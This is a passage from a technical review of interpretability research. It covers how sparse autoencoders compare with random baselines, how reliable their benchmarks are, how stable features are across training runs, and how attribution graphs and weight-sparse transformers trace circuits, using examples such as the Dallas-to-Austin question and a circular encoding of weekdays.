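Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best of the five designs in that study, despite poor reconstruction. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last of four. The two groups used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery, so tests on data with known features have not settled which design is best. We also can't use artificial data to determine how many features a dictionary for a real model has missed, because nobody knows whether real activations are sums of this kind.

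### Dictionaries with random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly frozen versions. The first kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values. The second kept the encoder's weights fixed at random values, so chance determined which texts activated each feature most. The third, called "soft-frozen," let the decoder's directions move only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more.

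The headline scores are close:

- Interpretability was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs. This is how accurately a language model can use a feature's label to judge which texts activate it.
- Probing accuracy was 0.69 against 0.72. The test picks the single feature that best indicates a concept, such as a person's profession, and uses it to classify texts.
- Editing scored 0.73 against 0.72. For example, the test moves some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French.

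No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
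| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability also varied. The soft-frozen version nearly matched the trained SAE, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

Chance can explain the probing result, because the test chooses the best of 73,728 features for each concept. If the features' usefulness for a concept followed a bell curve, the best one would be more than four standard deviations above the average. Korznikov and colleagues also conclude that a large enough dictionary will contain a feature that correlates with almost any concept.

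The baselines can still learn a good deal. Training can freely adjust the encoder that goes with a frozen decoder, and in the version shown in the table, the researchers drew the random directions to match the spread of real activations. The soft-frozen version can learn more. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have essentially no chance of closely matching an arbitrary true feature, but a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any target. That is about 30 times the typical value for a random direction in this space. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated similarities not far above 0.6 as evidence that a transcoder feature copies a neuron.

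A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.31. Under that limit, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so most of the performance remained. This result supports Korznikov and colleagues more than the headline result does.

Some of the other comparisons are weak evidence either way. The editing score averages two results: whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, a trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.53, and a frozen version that explained none of the variance scored 0.49. Because the score barely separates a working dictionary from a broken one, it can't show that random features are as good as learned ones.

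Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, so "match" overstates the overall result. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. Their data support the narrower claim that a good score on these tests does not show that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

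### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the SAEs. They used open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average and spread. In another they kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else. They also used Pythia models saved before any training.

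In the largest model, SAEs trained on the random versions got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the trained model. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that the same token no longer had a consistent input, and scores fell almost to chance.

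That last control suggests where the readable features come from. A random network turns the same input into the same output, so "Tuesday" produces similar activations each time it appears, and an SAE can find a Tuesday feature. More generally, suppose the input is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D with strengths z. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives:

$$x = Dz \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z$$

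A linear layer turns a sum of a few directions into a sum of a few new directions with exactly the same strengths. A nonlinear layer is less simple, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random layers could make this pattern more pronounced. They leave open whether preserving the pattern or strengthening it matters more in transformers.

The Tuesday feature therefore passes the earlier test for representation, but the network has not learned to use it. One contributor to the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* suggests that SAEs may learn features of the data instead of features of the model. The contributor also reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automatic labelling. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, proposes a way to score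 features without labelling them first, so that a weak or generous labeller affects the result less.

Heap and colleagues also found a measure that distinguishes the trained model's features from those of the random models, which the usual scores do not. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activations were spread over different tokens. In the random models, features tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if features there respond to meanings that many words can express. They do not claim that SAEs fail to find anything the model learned.

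### Whether the tests are at fault

If a test is too noisy, it can't distinguish real features from random ones, however good the real ones are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests, which includes several that Korznikov and colleagues used. Chanin ran each test five times on the same dictionary, changing only the random seed. For one-feature probing, two single scores had to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The main gap, between 0.69 and 0.72, is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues repeated their measurements on three training runs.

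Two other tests, which measure how precisely a dictionary can remove a concept, failed more seriously. At some settings, their scores fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better. The most reliable test was a version of probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Even so, when Chanin compared four variants of Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 measures showed a difference clearly greater than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction.

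Another weakness of the usual interpretability score is that it counts every feature equally. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 features. The ten features that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. The features that supplied the largest shares were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 random features from each dictionary. A sample of that size from 73,728 features has less than a 3% chance of including any of the top ten.

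Poor tests equally weaken the case that trained features are no better than random ones and the case for those features, because much of the evidence that SAEs work came from the same tests. Korznikov and colleagues recommend running a random baseline beside each new dictionary, which is an easy but partial remedy.

### Training again from a different start

If an SAE finds a model's features, a second SAE trained on the same data should find them too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. It paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so as to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in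 both cases.

The SAEs shared only 42% of their features in Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000 features, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the proportion of features found in only one. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others, and the fitted trend levelled off above zero. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the older L1 penalty overlapped more, and earlier studies of small SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features shared.

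Many features that appeared in only one run had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. A single run is also likely to miss some readable features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate each feature's chance of appearing in another run. The average was about 75%, with most features appearing either nearly always or almost never. This result is more favorable than Paulo and Belrose's, but the model and dictionary were small.

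Removing unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for their firing less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

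The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space. This would happen if, for example, the model used a ten-dimensional space and each SAE learned a different set of axes for it. The axes from two runs could all differ and still describe the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They also pooled features from many runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and used them to build a new SAE that reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

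A feature could recur across runs without being real, because every run uses the same penalty that causes absorption and could repeat the same mistake. Real features may also fail to recur when they represent rare concepts, since each run has few examples to learn from.

### Features made of other features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) called the units in a definitive list of features canonical. Such a list would have to be unique (no alternative is equally good), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no entry can be divided into simpler ones).

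Researchers tested completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary lacked that information. If it gets worse, the dictionary already represented that information, and the researchers can replace the related older features with the new one. In GPT-2, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for "make sure", while a dictionary of 768 had no similar feature. New features continued to appear in larger dictionaries.

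Researchers tested whether SAE features can be broken into simpler ones by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The meta-SAE approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The direction for Android broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given the labels of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled features that a small SAE learns directly from the activations.

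A larger dictionary can therefore merge simple features into combinations, as in the earlier example of colours and shapes. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include what distinguishes Einstein from others who fit the same description, such as Max Planck. And, as in the elephant example, even a perfect breakdown would not show that the model uses the parts. Leask and colleagues studied only two models, did not test very large dictionaries, and are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

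Geometry is another reason that some concepts may have no single matching feature. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that a single ReLU feature can exactly pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates all its examples from everything else. Requiring several features to fire together can isolate more concepts, but not all of them. For the rest, the lack of a clean feature would not mean that the model lacks the concept.

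### What would make a dictionary repeatable

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) look for conditions under which separate training runs must produce matching features. They call an SAE identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two runs give nearly the same feature directions and strengths on each input, apart from the features' order and sign.

Agreement on the directions is not enough. Take the dictionary used earlier, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (2, 2). The first two features rebuild it at strengths 2 and 2. The first and third also rebuild it exactly, at strengths 0.5 and 2.5:

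$$0.5\,(1,0) + 2.5\,(0.6,0.8) = (2,2)$$

Both descriptions use two features and have no error, but they differ in which features are present. Nelson and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise in general, even when the dictionary is perfectly stable.

They rule it out with a condition on the dictionary D. For strengths z on any features that appear in either of two observed descriptions, the length of the result must stay close to the length of z:

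$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

Here δ is a small number. The example is far from meeting this condition, because subtracting one description from the other gives strengths of (1.5, 2, −2.5), which rebuild to exactly zero even though they are far from zero. If δ is below 1, no two such descriptions can rebuild the same activation. Earlier theory required the condition to hold for every possible combination of features, which is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data, and show that the strengths are then nearly identifiable.

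The new design also lets features take negative strengths, so one feature can represent two opposite directions. It was more stable than a standard TopK SAE and reconstructed activations better. However, identifiability means that separate runs find the same features, which doesn't show that those features match the model. For example, if every run used the same fixed list of random directions, their dictionaries would agree perfectly.

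A feature that represents a meaning should also stay active when a text is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same TopK features stayed active in GPT-2. Common features nearly always did. For rarer ones, the chance of staying active fell from 65% to 50% as the researchers raised the number of active features from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference.

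The cause is how TopK chooses features. When more places are available, the features near the cut-off have very similar scores, so a small change in wording can reorder them and push one out. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps features from the original text ranked above their closest competing features on the paraphrase. This made the rarer features 8.8 percentage points more likely to survive, with little effect on reconstruction. Some of the remaining losses may be correct, since a feature for a particular word should switch off when the word disappears. The "rare" features in this study fired on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, so the averages leave out features as specific as one for a London borough or a chemical element.

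## Tracing how features combine to produce an output

Knowing which features are active when a model answers a question does not show how the model reached the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". Haiku may have taken two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it may have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow text like this. A Texas feature could be active either way, because a model can represent the state without using that representation to produce its answer.

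To find out, researchers have to trace the circuit behind the answer. They have done this for the Dallas question in two models, using learned features in one and ordinary neurons in the other.

### Estimating which units matter

Researchers can measure a unit's importance directly by ablating it and running the model again. In Llama 3.1 8B, testing every neuron this way would take hundreds of thousands of runs for a single question. Researchers instead use gradients to estimate every unit's effect at once. A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every unit.

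They first have to choose a number to explain. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For the Dallas question the number could be m, the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". The same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, for which the answer is Sacramento, provides a comparison. If a unit has the value v on the Dallas prompt and v′ on the Oakland prompt, its attribution score is:

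$$(v - v') \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

If a neuron has a value of 3 on the Dallas prompt and 1 on the Oakland prompt, and its gradient is 0.4, it scores (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. Giving the neuron its Oakland value on the Dallas prompt should therefore cut Austin's lead by 0.8. Units with the same value on both prompts score zero, so the scores reflect only what distinguishes the two cities, not what the prompts share, such as the request for a capital.

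The estimate is reliable only when the model responds roughly in proportion to the change. If small changes leave a later neuron off, the gradient through it is zero, even though a larger change might turn it on. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats the attention patterns and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as fixed multipliers for that prompt, which makes the calculation linear. This simplification affects only the ranking of units, because the researchers then test the circuit in the original model.

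### Keeping the circuit and removing the rest

The test keeps the highest-scoring units and ablates the others by setting each to its average over a dataset. Let m(C) be the value of m when only the circuit C still works normally, and m(C̄) its value when everything except the circuit does. M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every unit ablated. Arora and colleagues use two standard measures, with each m averaged over many prompts:

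$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model scores Austin above the alternative by a margin of 5, and the margin falls to 1 when every unit is ablated. If the margin is 4.6 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If the margin is 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0.

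Completeness shows whether a circuit has left out a second route. If a model had both a two-step route and a memorised shortcut, each strong enough to produce "Austin" by itself, a circuit containing only the two-step route would have a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness would also be 1, because the shortcut would still produce the same output with the circuit ablated.

Both measures can miss flaws in a circuit. They average over prompts before dividing, so errors can cancel. If the full model favours the right answer by 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit favours it by 7 on one and 1 on the other, faithfulness is still 1 (taking the fully ablated model's value as 0). A difference between two logits also leaves out every other word, so a circuit could preserve Austin's lead over Sacramento while the model ranked "the" above both. And if every prompt in the dataset asks for a capital,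 the average values supply the information that the answer is a capital, even when the units that normally compute this are outside the circuit.

### An attribution graph for the Dallas question

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind the Haiku study. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to that point:

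$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\,\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here a holds the activations of one layer's features, and W holds the directions those features write to layer ℓ. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 22%.

Errors build up when the transcoder replaces every MLP layer at once. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the version with the transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate version for each prompt. They add whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce as "error nodes" and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because of these two changes.

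With these parts fixed, the features' direct effects on one another simply add up. The effect of feature s on feature t is the activation of s multiplied by a weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature fires only if its weighted inputs total more than 1.5. A Texas feature with activation 2 and weight 0.5 adds 1, and a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 adds 1.2. The total is 2.2, so the "say Austin" feature fires, but neither input would have been enough alone.

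An attribution graph draws each active feature as a node and each of these effects as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes, which typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. This still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group features with related roles by hand. The Texas group, for example, includes a feature that responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this question.

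The finished diagram for the Dallas prompt has one path from Dallas to Texas to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also has direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku both reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut.

### Swapping Texas for California

The diagram describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by changing features in Haiku itself. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

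They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt's graph, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Haiku must have a step that turns a representation of a state into the name of its capital. The swap also worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

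The experiment does not show how much the shortcut contributes to the normal answer. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, which could overwhelm a shortcut that matters at ordinary strength. They also usually tried the intervention over different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect, and the way the intervention works guaranteed some of the agreement between features. For these reasons, they rely most on the changes in Haiku's output.

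### The same task traced through ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the case study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without training a transcoder. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals and used RelP to find the neurons that contributed most to each answer. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

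The groups match those in the Haiku study, although the model and the units are different. Changing the strength of any group except the "state" group changed the model's answer in the expected way. For example, with the Texas neurons suppressed, Llama still named a state capital, but the wrong one. For most of the 50 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

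The individual neurons match their group names only loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un". The 23 neurons are also only 9% of those that passed the threshold, and the researchers chose them partly because they were easy to interpret. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory post based on about 20 hours' work, similarly reports that most neurons in a small Gemma model looked uninterpretable on the Dallas question, although a few had a large effect. Setting one neuron to the value it had on a prompt about San Francisco raised the probability of "Sacramento" from almost zero to 15%.

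### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues used subject-verb agreement to measure how small a circuit can be and still work. Hand-picked neurons make a good illustration but do not show this. In a typical pair of prompts, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Harder prompts put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

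A circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful and complete. Earlier studies had made neurons look much worse because they used the MLP layer's output, which is what it adds to the residual stream, instead of its neurons' activations. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs. This fits the earlier point that the nonlinearity singles out individual neurons, whereas the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary.

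With integrated gradients, SAE features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but with RelP the difference disappeared. The comparison favored the SAEs because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra node.

A person could read descriptions of the 200 neurons in an afternoon, but those neurons don't completely explain how the model chooses a verb. The attention layers were still running, and they carry information about the subject to the verb's position. The connections were also far less sparse than the neurons. In a separate test on the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness, too many for a person to read in an afternoon.

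### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into the Dallas prompt, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that this was true for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they estimate that they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes are one reason, because they have no inputs and a path that reaches one cannot be traced back any further. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features back to the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. With transcoders trained separately on each layer, the figure was only 37%. Errors are worst on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled letters, it refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The graph therefore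 could not show how the model had recognised the request, which a safety researcher would want to know.

Another problem is that the method fixes the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct.

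Graphs normally include only active features, so they also miss cases where the output depends on a feature staying inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for famous people suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, and these are among millions of inactive features.

Finally, a transcoder can match the model's activations without working the same way. An early feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to late layers, so the transcoder can merge several of the model's steps into one. On a prompt that paired Zagreb with Croatia and left a blank for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features across successive layers, while the cross-layer version combined them into features at layer 1. This is convenient if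 the later layers only repeat the earlier ones, but Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in the ordinary transcoders, which the cross-layer graph did not show. The direct arrows from Dallas to Austin could therefore be a real shortcut or a series of steps that the transcoder merged.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict how ablating one feature affects another. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of these effects was 0.72. Predictions for whole layers were reasonable one layer after a change but became much worse in later layers as errors accumulated.

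### When a small change reshuffles the features

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found another source of error in graphs that connect SAE features at neighbouring layers. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features, and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. An intervention at the previous layer raises the third score by 0.2. An ordinary attribution graph considers only the two features that were already active, so it predicts no change. But the third feature is now in the top two, so its activation rises from 0 to 3.1 and the second feature's falls from 3 to 0.

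Li tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs, all for small Pythia models. Setting a single feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that turned on or off accounted for most of the total change in activations.

Li's proposed remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then picks the top k again. For one pair of SAEs, this cut the median error in predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Li then put the predicted activations back into the model to see how well they predicted its preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the ordinary graph, and 0.237 for assuming that the intervention had no effect. The margin graph's more accurate feature predictions therefore predicted the verb preference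 less accurately than assuming no effect did.

This happens because Li's test kept the reconstruction error at its old value. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's output changes by more than the model's own activation does, and the reconstruction error would normally change to cancel the excess. Some of the switching on and off therefore comes from the SAE's cut-off and has little to do with the model. Attribution graphs have a related weakness, because their error nodes have no inputs and so cannot respond to an intervention.

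The problem was much smaller in an SAE with an ordinary ReLU, where feature activations rise gradually from zero. Cross-layer transcoders use thresholds, so their activations also jump when features switch on, but Li did not test them. The output test covered only one task and one pair of SAEs. If someone needs only the new activations, rerunning the model is usually quicker than using either graph and gives the exact answer.

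### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models that are easier to trace, instead of improving the tracing method. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

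The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well with every other node fixed at its average over the training text. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance.

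One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron fires on any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to select the matching closing mark. Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit can explain both where the head attends and what it copies.

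Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It has a signal that detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over the text so far. If the signal is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, and a flat list of the same length gives 0.1. But a nested list of 40 tokens gives only 0.05, less than the short flat one. If this account is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Adding unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list had the opposite effect, also as predicted. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

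This is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score because the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs they had not used to find it.

One circuit in these models does a two-step lookup similar to the one in the Dallas example, although the models cannot answer questions about Dallas. To work out whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string, the model first copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its value. Later it searches for that name and retrieves the type. Gao and colleagues understand this circuit less completely than the one for quotation marks.

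For a sparse model of fixed size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Using a larger model improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits readable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

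They have also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar attempt on a different task had a weaker effect. If this works at larger scale, researchers could train a sparse model to cover one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, rather than everything the ordinary model does.

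### From single prompts to general behaviour

The Dallas graph explains one answer to one prompt. Its error nodes and attention patterns are specific to that prompt, so a prompt about Oakland needs a new graph. To explain how Haiku names capitals in general, researchers would have to show that the same parts do the same jobs across many prompts, and identify when they don't.

Some parts do recur. The "say a capital" neuron in Llama had a consistent effect across most of the 50 questions, though the questions all followed the same pattern. But when Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders had narrower features. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism without sharing a feature.

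Many of the largest weights between features are interference weights, which connect features that are never active together. This makes it hard to base a general account on the weights, even though they are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues reduced the problem by counting connections more heavily when their features are often active at the same time. This made many more connections interpretable, but it handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active alongside it. Their clearest results came when they looked only at features active on simple addition problems, where most connections made sense.

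Even sparse models are hard to read unless the reader starts from a task. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit just by reading the weights. They doubt that this is true of the bracket-counting circuit, where the parts they describe have 283 connections and the parts they leave out have another 1,217.

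Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters across the kind of text the model was trained on. They ablated each sampled weight separately and found where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 simple rules for recognising those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

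To test a rule, they ablated the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If ablating the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units, but keeping it where the rule applies limits the increase to 2, the rule has recovered 80% of the effect. They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover little. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect where it applied and no more than 25% elsewhere, and if it applied to at most half of the text. It also had to work reliably on ten new samples of text.

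| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code, from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had a reliable rule. But most of the nonzero weights had none, even in small models designed to be readable. The test is lenient in that a rule only has to specify when a weight matters, not what it contributes. It can also be too strict, because a weight that does two clear jobs might fail if no single short rule covers both.

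## Curves, circles and other structure that single detectors miss

Each feature in an attribution graph is a single direction and can be weakly or strongly active. This works well for a property such as "about Texas", but less well for a date, a count or a position, which can take many values in a fixed order. Language models often store such quantities along a curve in a small part of activation space. Researchers call such a curve or surface a manifold.

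### A week on a circle

Suppose a model uses two numbers to store the day of the week, and places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. Each day is then 51.4 degrees further round than the one before:

| Day | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
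| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first number can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, but the pair identifies every day. It also makes arithmetic easy, because going forward two days is a rotation by 102.9 degrees:

$$(x, y) \to (-0.22x - 0.97y,\;\; 0.97x - 0.22y)$$

This takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday, with no special rule for the end of the week.

An SAE would probably represent the circle with seven features, one pointing at each day. A feature that points at Monday and fires only above 0.7 responds to Monday alone, since Tuesday and Sunday reach only 0.62. These seven features are accurate and easy to label, but someone reading the list would not learn that the days form a circle or that a rotation moves between them.

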